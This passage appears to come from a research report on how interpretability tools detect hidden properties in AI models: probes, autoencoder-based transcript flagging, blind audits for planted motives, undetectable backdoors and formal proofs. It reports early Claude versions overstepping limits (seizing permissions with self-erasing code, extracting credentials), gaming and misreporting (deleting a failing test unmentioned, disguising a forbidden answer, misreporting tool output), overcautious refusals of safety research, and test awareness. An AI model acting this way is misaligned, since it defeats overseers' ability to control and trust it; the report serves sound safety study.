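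A third source of labels is a generic contrast. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic detected models that behave normally until a trigger appears. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference as a probe. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The researchers suspected that it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated triggered from normal behaviour. A property that nobody planted may change the activations much less.

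Finally, inspectors can reuse a probe from an earlier model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to eight models derived from them. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation of 30 degrees still leaves 87% of the separation along the old direction, which is often enough for the probe to work. However, each derived model had the same architecture as its base. Probes also largely carried over from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma, but a latent-reasoning model trained from scratch has no earlier model whose probes inspectors could reuse.

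If a model can reason either in writing or in latent steps, as CODI can during training, inspectors may be able to label the property from its written solution to each problem, then train the probe on its latent steps for the same problem. The labels would be right only if the model reasons similarly in both modes, which inspectors would have to check with planted cases.

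## Searching for properties nobody specified

A probe can detect only a property that an inspector has already named. A new model may have properties that nobody thought to name, such as a habit it learned from faulty training data or a single motive behind several odd behaviours. To look for these, inspectors have to examine the model's internal states without choosing a property in advance.

A search for properties nobody specified has no labels, so nobody can calculate an AUROC or a detection rate for it. Unlike a probe test, which ends once the inspector has scored the held-out examples, an open search stops when the time or money runs out. If the team has found nothing by then, it may have read the wrong transcripts. The team also cannot say what share of the possible properties it has covered, because nobody has a list of them.

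Open search also turns up chance findings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features, and an inspector looks at every feature whose activity on a transcript reaches a level seen in only 1 in 1,000 ordinary transcripts. About 100 features would qualify on an ordinary transcript, and a few might have alarming labels. An inspector who picks out the most alarming ones can build a convincing story from noise. Open search is therefore mainly useful for generating hypotheses, which other methods have to test.

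### Flagging transcripts by unusual feature activity

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to pick out transcripts worth reading. The model's system card describes the procedure:

1. Staff listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. Software built pairs of texts with and without each concept and used them to identify the matching features. Staff added other features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
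2. At intervals during post-training, the training that follows pretraining, they sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts. The team removed groups in which the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing dialogue for a fictional liar.
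5. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst cases.

So staff did specify the concepts, but they did not specify what the model might be doing when a feature became active. The maximum does not dilute a brief signal as an average would, but it tends to be higher for long transcripts because they have more chances of a high value.

Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. If staff tracked 50 independent features (a number chosen for illustration), about 40% of ordinary transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) would get at least one flag. Most of the selection would then depend on the later steps, where a Claude model helps decide which transcripts are dull. The card gives no figure for how often those steps discard something a person would have wanted to see.

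In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored. It eventually found them. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran shell commands from there. A third episode exposed a bug in the training scenario. The task required deleting files, but the model had no deletion tool and emptied the files instead, while a feature related to guilt was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally binding.

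All of these actions were visible in the transcripts, and the card does not compare the method with a monitor that reads only text. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search exposed, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Doing so might have trained the model to suppress the features without changing its behavior.

Researchers also can't tell from a feature's label which way the feature pushes behaviour. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit signed code without giving it the necessary credentials, and the model tried to extract them from another program's memory. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched for credentials less, often because it refused the task as unsafe. When they suppressed the feature, the model also searched less, because it pursued the task by ordinary means.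 Someone who saw only that the feature was active could not have predicted either result.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A comparison narrows the search to what has changed. Inspectors run two versions of a model on the same prompts and calculate, for each feature $j$,

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{new}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{old}},$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average activation. They then read the features with the largest increases and decreases. Anything that both versions share to the same degree cancels out.

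Anthropic compared several post-training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. It used a single autoencoder, after checking that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across the checkpoints. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as intended. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, possibly because the model associated those tests less with fiction. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many tests, which Anthropic reported without an explanation. Anthropic saw nothing particularly concerning. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had revealed a large rise in evaluation awareness on alignment tests.

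This method cannot detect a problem that was already present in the older version. For Mythos Preview, staff took transcripts of misbehaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and final versions continue them. The final version cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but it was modestly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. Comparing only post-training checkpoints could easily have missed behaviours that came from pretraining.

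Anthropic also struggled to explain the changes it did see. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activity did not have a fixed meaning. In some cases staff found the cause more easily by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour.

Comparing a model with the previous release is harder than comparing checkpoints, because two separately trained models do not share a set of features. Researchers can train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models that gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction is close to zero in the older model, the feature may be new. But researchers still have to decide which layers of the two models correspond.

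### Describing activations in text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of an activation in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under inspection. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error,

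$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The team scores each reconstruction by the share of the variation in activations that it captures. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

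The objective does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. The team therefore starts by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short passages. This training usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then penalises the verbaliser for drifting far from this starting point.

The method can produce fluent but false descriptions because it includes no check on whether they are true. A false detail can still help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. The verbaliser receives one activation, not the passage, so it may have to guess at specifics, and its early training on tidy summaries makes the guesses sound confident. The prompt for those summaries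 also asked Claude to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", so descriptions may sound like reports of the model's thoughts partly because of that prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

False statements about the input were common, and training did not make them less common. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. An inspector can check statements about the input against the original text, but has no equivalent reference for the more important statements about the model's reasoning.

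The researchers tested for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether a description captured something the model used. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, with some odd completions. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but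 it worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

To detect evaluation awareness, the team used the rule from the Opus 4.6 system card, which flags a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test. The rule flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from internal coding work, both about designing evaluations. If those two were errors, the false-alarm rate per token would be about 0.08%. The rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the rule flagged 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

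These rates are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the rule found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens it checked were too few to cover a response of several thousand.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these tools before it released Opus 4.6. Its system card calls the verbaliser an "activation oracle", a name the company later dropped.

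The most successful investigation began with an obvious fault in early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle's descriptions mentioned Russian several words before "vodka" appeared in the message, and an autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same point. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions named that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned others.

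This led staff to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. These are strong corroboration because they are evidence that does not depend on the interpretability tools. The card reports the behaviour only in earlier versions.

In another case, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. When a calculator was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, the model claimed that it had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so staff suspected a deliberate lie. They built an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and that this earlier result had outweighed the calculator's.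 The deception features became active only after the model had given the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had not planned to deceive but had probably registered the discrepancy afterwards. The card describes no specific fix.

The tools also helped explain why the model refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Features for harmful and deceptive content were active on the user's request, before the model began its reply. This suggested that the model had mistaken the research for misuse rather than invented an excuse. Anthropic had already tried to reduce such refusals, and the rate had fallen from around 60% in the previous generation to 14%.

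An early version of the model referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment on deceptive behaviour. The prompt used the experiment's format but did not mention the company. The early version never followed the instructions. Anthropic made no targeted correction, and the final version rarely mentioned Jones Foods. However, the oracle's descriptions still included the company's name and December 2024, the month the experiment appeared. This suggests that the association survived, which would have been hard to detect from the final model's outputs. The evidence for this comes from the oracle alone, although the early version's replies make it more credible.

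By contrast, when Anthropic monitored test-awareness features during training, most of what it learned was also evident from the text. One group of these features correctly indicated that the model suspected a test in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts, and in most of those the model had stated its suspicion in the text.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored feature activity on a larger scale than before and used the verbaliser to study individual transcripts. Most of the worrying findings come from earlier versions of the model.

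In two of them, the model covered up something it had done. In one, it gained permissions it was not supposed to have by inserting code into a configuration file, and it designed the code to erase itself after running. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser's output described a cleanup to avoid detection. In the other, a database search that was accidentally too broad showed the model an answer it had been told not to look up. The model submitted that answer and widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspicious.

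Much of this was visible in the text, where the model called the first method "sneaky" and openly discussed the suspicious margin. The internal evidence was more useful for establishing when the misconduct began. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, but features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident and then deliberately covered that up. Anthropic says it has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

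In two further cases, the model seemed to reason about a grader without mentioning one. One task prohibited macros (small automated scripts), but the model used one and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbaliser described this as a signal to possible checkers. In the other case, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens.

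The corroboration here is weaker. An autoencoder feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, but staff found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser because the references recurred so often, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn one. But the instructions for the deletion task mentioned a reward, so the verbaliser may partly have been describing the prompt. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected the model's actions.

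Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in Opus 4.6 with an artificial task. They asked the model for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised and used the edit to steer the model, which produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. The result was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and could not be reproduced through the public interface.

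Anthropic also applied the verbaliser to Mythos Preview's automated behavioural tests. It classed 7.6% of the model's turns as showing awareness of being tested, mostly without the model saying so, and another 9.4% as ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the share classed as showing awareness was roughly 0.3%. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both methods flagged.

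Anthropic has continued to use interpretability as one source of evidence among several in later releases. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same kind of monitoring as the one for Mythos Preview. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests, which were outside the interpretability inspection. The outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing as the evidence Anthropic draws on.

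### Blind searches for a planted motive

These case studies do not show how often an open search succeeds. Researchers can measure that by planting a property in a model and having investigators search for it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. They used the remaining five to check whether the model had learned the general motive of pleasing reward models.

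Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden motive. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. The exercise showed that a blind audit can succeed, but not how much interpretability contributed beyond reading the data, because no team had the weights without the data.

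Later work with automated auditors made the dependence on data clearer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI agent succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have helped largely by letting the agent search for incriminating text.

The NLA study therefore trained its tools only on generic data. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same planted motive. A run succeeded if the agent's report established that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

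This is a clear improvement from a very low starting point. If each run has a 13% chance of success and runs are independent, ten runs have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten reports were correct.

The benefit also depended on what else the agent could read:

| Access to training data | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
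| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because searching the data worked well by itself |
| All training data | Success rose |

Agents with only the pretraining data did better than agents with the full training data. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, whereas the others looked mainly at data from the later stages of training. NLAs helped agents connect the odd habits in the model's outputs to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve success under any condition.

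Several features of the benchmark probably made the NLA's task easier. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not the underlying idea. The paper's other quantitative tests used NLAs trained at that later depth, so an inspector who followed that choice would have missed the motive. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. This was reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. The model had also read documents that explicitly described its motive. A motive that emerged gradually from rewards might have no such description for a verbaliser to draw on.

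### What carries over to a new architecture

| Method | What it needs | Main difficulty on a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript search | An autoencoder, pairs of texts for each concept and a calibration set | Staff must train a new dictionary and choose which loops, latent steps or stores to record |
| Comparison with a predecessor | An earlier model with corresponding internals | A design trained from scratch may have none |
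| Comparison of checkpoints | Copies saved during the same training run | It misses whatever was already present in the first copy |
| NLA | Two retrained copies of the model | Training is expensive, and text alone may provide no examples of latent states |

Comparing a model with its predecessor is the weakest of these methods when the design is new. It is still possible if the developer converted an existing model, as Google did with DiffusionGemma. A model trained from scratch can instead be compared with a matched control that lacks the new mechanism, although differences between the two training runs would add noise. Checkpoints from the model's own training are easier to compare, and they should include one from early in pretraining.

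An NLA doesn't need an earlier model, but it has to be trained on the new model's activations. For Gemma 3 27B, a conventional open model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. If the model looped 32 times per token, describing every loop would take about 160 million. Inspectors would have to sample, and could miss a brief signal, as the team did in the blackmail test.

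Latent steps pose a more basic problem because the first stage of NLA training pairs each activation with a summary of the text that produced it. A continuous-thought model may take many steps after the last word of the prompt, and the text would be the same for all of them. The verbaliser could not learn to distinguish the steps from summaries of that text, so it would have to learn this through the reconstruction objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report testing whether it can. Before relying on an NLA for such a model, inspectors could give the model problems with known intermediate results and check whether the NLA's descriptions change at the right step. They could also run a blind search for a planted motive with the same tools, time and access as the real inspection.

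## What a clean inspection does not certify

An inspection is clean when every probe stays below its threshold and the open search finds nothing of concern. How much a clean result should lower our estimate of the danger depends mostly on how often the inspection would detect a dangerous property if one were present.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Let $p$ be the chance that a model has the property before anyone inspects it, $d$ the share of models with the property that the inspection catches, and $f$ the share of models without it that raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of the property is

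$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The figures in this subsection are illustrative. Suppose 5% of models have the property ($p$), the inspection detects it in 80% of those models ($d$), and it wrongly flags 10% of the rest ($f$). Of 1,000 models, 50 have the property, and the inspection misses 10 of them. It also clears 855 of the other 950. So 10 of the 865 cleared models have the property, or about 1.2%. If the inspection catches only 30%, it misses 35, and the chance that a cleared model has the property is 35 in 890, or about 3.9%.

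| Chance before | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 16% |
| 50% | 18% | 44% |

Nobody has good evidence for the first column when an architecture is new, because no earlier models of that kind exist to count. Inspectors can avoid this problem by reporting only how much the result changes the odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of the property by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, whatever the odds were before. With 80% detection the odds fall by a factor of 4.5, and with 30% by a factor of about 1.3. If $d$ equals $f$, a clean result does not change the odds. At the 12 to 15% success rate of the automated audits described above, one clean run would lower a 5% chance only to about 4.8%.

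Inspectors estimate $d$ by planting the property in copies of the model. If they find it in all $n$ copies, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$. For 20 copies this lower bound is about 86%, because a tool with that detection rate would find all 20 about one time in 20. If the tool misses one of the 20, the bound falls to about 78%. To support a rate of at least 95%, inspectors would need 59 detections without a miss, and for 99% they would need 299.

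These bounds apply only to cases like the planted ones. Twenty copies trained with the same recipe and different random seeds may be closer to one independent case than to twenty. Suppose a tool catches 80% of the cases that resemble the planted ones and 10% of the rest, and real cases are split evenly between the two groups. Its overall detection rate is then 45%, and a clean result lowers a 5% prior chance of a real case to 3.1%, compared with 1.2% if the tool caught 80% of all cases.

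Small remaining chances also add up. If inspectors clear a model of ten independent properties and each still has a 1.2% chance of being present, the chance that the model has at least one of them is about 11%, not counting any property nobody thought to look for.

### What the tools leave unexplained

To claim that a property is absent, inspectors would have to account for everything in the model's activations that could encode it, but their tools describe only part of those activations. The natural language autoencoders in the previous section captured 60 to 80% of the variation in activations. The rest may matter more than its size suggests, because a state that rarely occurs adds little to the variation averaged over ordinary text.

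A tool's description of a model can also change when it shouldn't, such as when the input is only reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for rewordings that change which features appear most active in sparse autoencoders and similar networks that stand in for part of a language model. In their leading example, the top features for one request describe culturing a pathogen. After some words are replaced with synonyms, the top features describe workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would block the first request and let the second through.

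The overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after a rewording is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the autoencoder on GPT-2, the most damaging single-word swaps reduced this overlap to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 shared features out of 20. When another model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or about 5 shared features. The overlap was higher for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 after word swaps and 0.54 after full rewrites.

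The autoencoder may not cause all of this instability. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-word swaps, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect a change in the computation. Stable features alone would not show that a model is safe. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in showing the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. Even a stand-in that closely reproduces the model's activations may have too few features to include the unsafe one.

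### Inputs nobody tested

If inspectors run a model on 10,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use and the property they are looking for never appears, they can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 0.03% of such requests. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 cases a day. The bound also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, and an attacker can deliberately send requests that don't.

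Understanding a mechanism on one input does not certify that it will work the same way on similar inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had classified as attending to the previous occurrence of a repeated word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention would stay the same under every small change to the numbers representing the input. For changes of up to 0.0005 per number, they could prove this for one head in all 60 sentences and for the other in only one sentence. Even a change four times as large, 0.002, is only about 7% of the way to the nearest different token. Heads with the same label can therefore have very different guarantees, although a failed proof does not show that the attention moved.

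*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports the same kind of weakness in vision models. When researchers identified the circuit behind a behaviour by checking sampled inputs, even tiny changes to an input could make the circuit disagree with the full network.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if an inspector finds a harmless circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly, other explanations may fit just as well, so the true explanation may not be harmless. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

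The team first looked for circuits. It found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average 536 ways to interpret the units of each as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The team then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that held their intermediate values. A place counted as a match only if changing the value there changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from both searches contradict one another, because they involve different steps or put the same steps in different units.

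The circuit search found more explanations in larger networks, with the median count rising from 38 for networks with two units per layer to 910,000 for those with five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, so a network that has to use its capacity efficiently may leave less room for alternatives. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

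Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and nobody can run such a count on a language model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In reply to their own result, they suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

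The reply works for the claim that a model uses some information, because if changing a state changes the behaviour, the inspector has learned something true even if other explanations also fit. It does not work for the claim that a model lacks something harmful, because a harmless explanation does not rule out a harmful one that fits the same evidence. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out either, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The team takes a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give causal grounds for leaving any part out.

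### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools could narrow all of these gaps, but cryptography limits what any efficient tool can detect. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. They also proved, under the same assumptions, that in some simple kinds of network no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with the full weights and training data.

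The theorem is about a trainer who deliberately hides a backdoor. It gives no reason to think ordinary training produces such backdoors, and the part about access to weights does not cover today's language models. The theorem matters most to inspectors who cannot trust a model's source, for example because they downloaded the weights or an attacker may have tampered with the training.

A researcher at ARC, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that mechanistic analysis of a finished model would be hopeless if someone had scrambled its weights thoroughly enough. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. ARC therefore hopes to monitor training and record structure as it forms in the weights. So far it has no non-trivial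 example that it fully understands, but the argument is another reason for inspectors to ask for intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model.

### Changes after the inspection

A clean result applies to one version of a system in one configuration. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the directions that a probe relies on. Memory that lasts between sessions gives the model inputs that no inspector has seen, even though the weights stay the same. New tools can make a harmless tendency dangerous without changing the weights or, at first, the activations. For example, a model that tends to search for passwords does little damage if it cannot open files, but could do more once it can.

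Repeating the whole inspection after every change would be slow, so developers will want to argue that an earlier result still applies. Anthropic argued this for some of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Its expert red-teaming and its trials of whether the model helps people plan biological attacks took so long that staff ran them on an earlier snapshot, then used faster automated tests to check that the snapshot's capabilities were comparable to the later version's. That is reasonable for capabilities, which benchmarks measure fairly directly. No such shortcut exists for hidden motives, because two versions could get the same scores and still have different motives.

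A developer can make it obvious when an inspection result no longer applies by publishing a hash of the inspected weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does) and listing the tools, memory settings and loop limits the inspection covered.

### What a guarantee would look like

A guarantee would have to cover inputs that nobody ran. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to derive one from an explanation of a network. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then looked for calculations $C$ that take a model's weights and return a number, together with a proof that for every model $M$ of this kind

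$$C(M) \le \text{average accuracy of } M \text{ over all inputs}.$$

The obvious way to bound the model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. The bound then equals the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the computation by 64, so the method is useless for anything much larger.

The team therefore studied how the models work. A model attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses part of this explanation only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times less computation than the exhaustive check and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation cut the computation by up to another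 factor of 16, but the best of them guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%.

The bound falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose that 50 components each deviate from their explanation by up to 0.1. Random deviations would largely cancel, leaving a total of about 0.7. But if we don't know how the deviations combine, the proof has to allow for a total of 5. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained error as a key challenge for the approach.

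The method thus quantifies the effect of incomplete understanding, which most interpretability results do not. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to judge mechanistic explanations that researchers found by other means, since more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. It could help researchers choose among the many explanations that fit a network, although several might support equally good proofs.

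Before anyone can prove that a model has a property, someone has to state that property in mathematical terms. That is easy for "outputs the largest number", but nobody has a formal definition of deception that a verifier could check against a model's weights. A proof also needs a description of the inputs it covers, and while it is easy to list every sequence of four numbers, nobody can specify all the requests that a connected system will receive.

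### How far such proofs have scaled

Researchers have since proved narrower properties of much larger networks. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a model the size of GPT-2 small on the task of closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Somani first looked for an exact circuit in the trained network, but the small circuits were only nearly right and made mistakes on new data. So Somani rebuilt the model, removing its normalisation layers, which complicate proofs, and replacing selected attention heads with short programs.

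The resulting circuit has only three connections. A solver proved that the circuit picks the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that its choice stays the same under small changes to the last internal state, and that each connection matters for some prompts. The check took 67 seconds. For the equivalent task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani stresses that the proof covers only the rebuilt model, not the original, and only the listed prompts. The solver also found a failure outside the list.

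| Work | Largest model | What the proofs cover | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, 2024 | One-layer transformer | Minimum accuracy of the whole model | Every possible input |
| Hadad and colleagues, February 2026 | Standard vision networks | A circuit's output stays close to the network's | Continuous regions around chosen images |
| Somani, July 2026 | Rebuilt model of GPT-2 size | A circuit picks the right quotation mark | 1,280 listed prompts |
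| Ladner and Althoff, September 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | Largest error of a stand-in, one layer at a time | Regions around rewordings of chosen sentences |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Stability of attention patterns | Very small changes to chosen inputs |

In September, Ladner and Althoff bounded the error of a GPT-2 autoencoder at each layer, but the bound grew in later layers until the features arguably meant little. Attacks also found larger errors in those layers, so the increase is not only due to loose bounds. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the bound at one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive rewording. Verifying a whole model would also require the region proved safe at each layer to contain every output the previous layer can produce. At the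 layer they tried, the region was about five times too small.

Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of the cases they tried on GPT-2 medium, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%, so many true statements went unproved. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, their method estimates part of its error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a certificate that rests partly on samples is weaker than a proof from the weights alone.

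None of these proofs covers a large model that reasons in loops or latent steps, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. The closest work is on very small recurrent networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, studies networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with ten parameters, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it had not managed to understand one with 432.

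ARC has concluded that it should aim for good estimates instead of strict proofs. Such an estimate would use the structure of the weights to predict how often a model fails catastrophically, even if no test had produced a failure. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that beats sampling on average. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random weights lack, and ARC is still working out how to identify and use that structure.

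### Claims about experience

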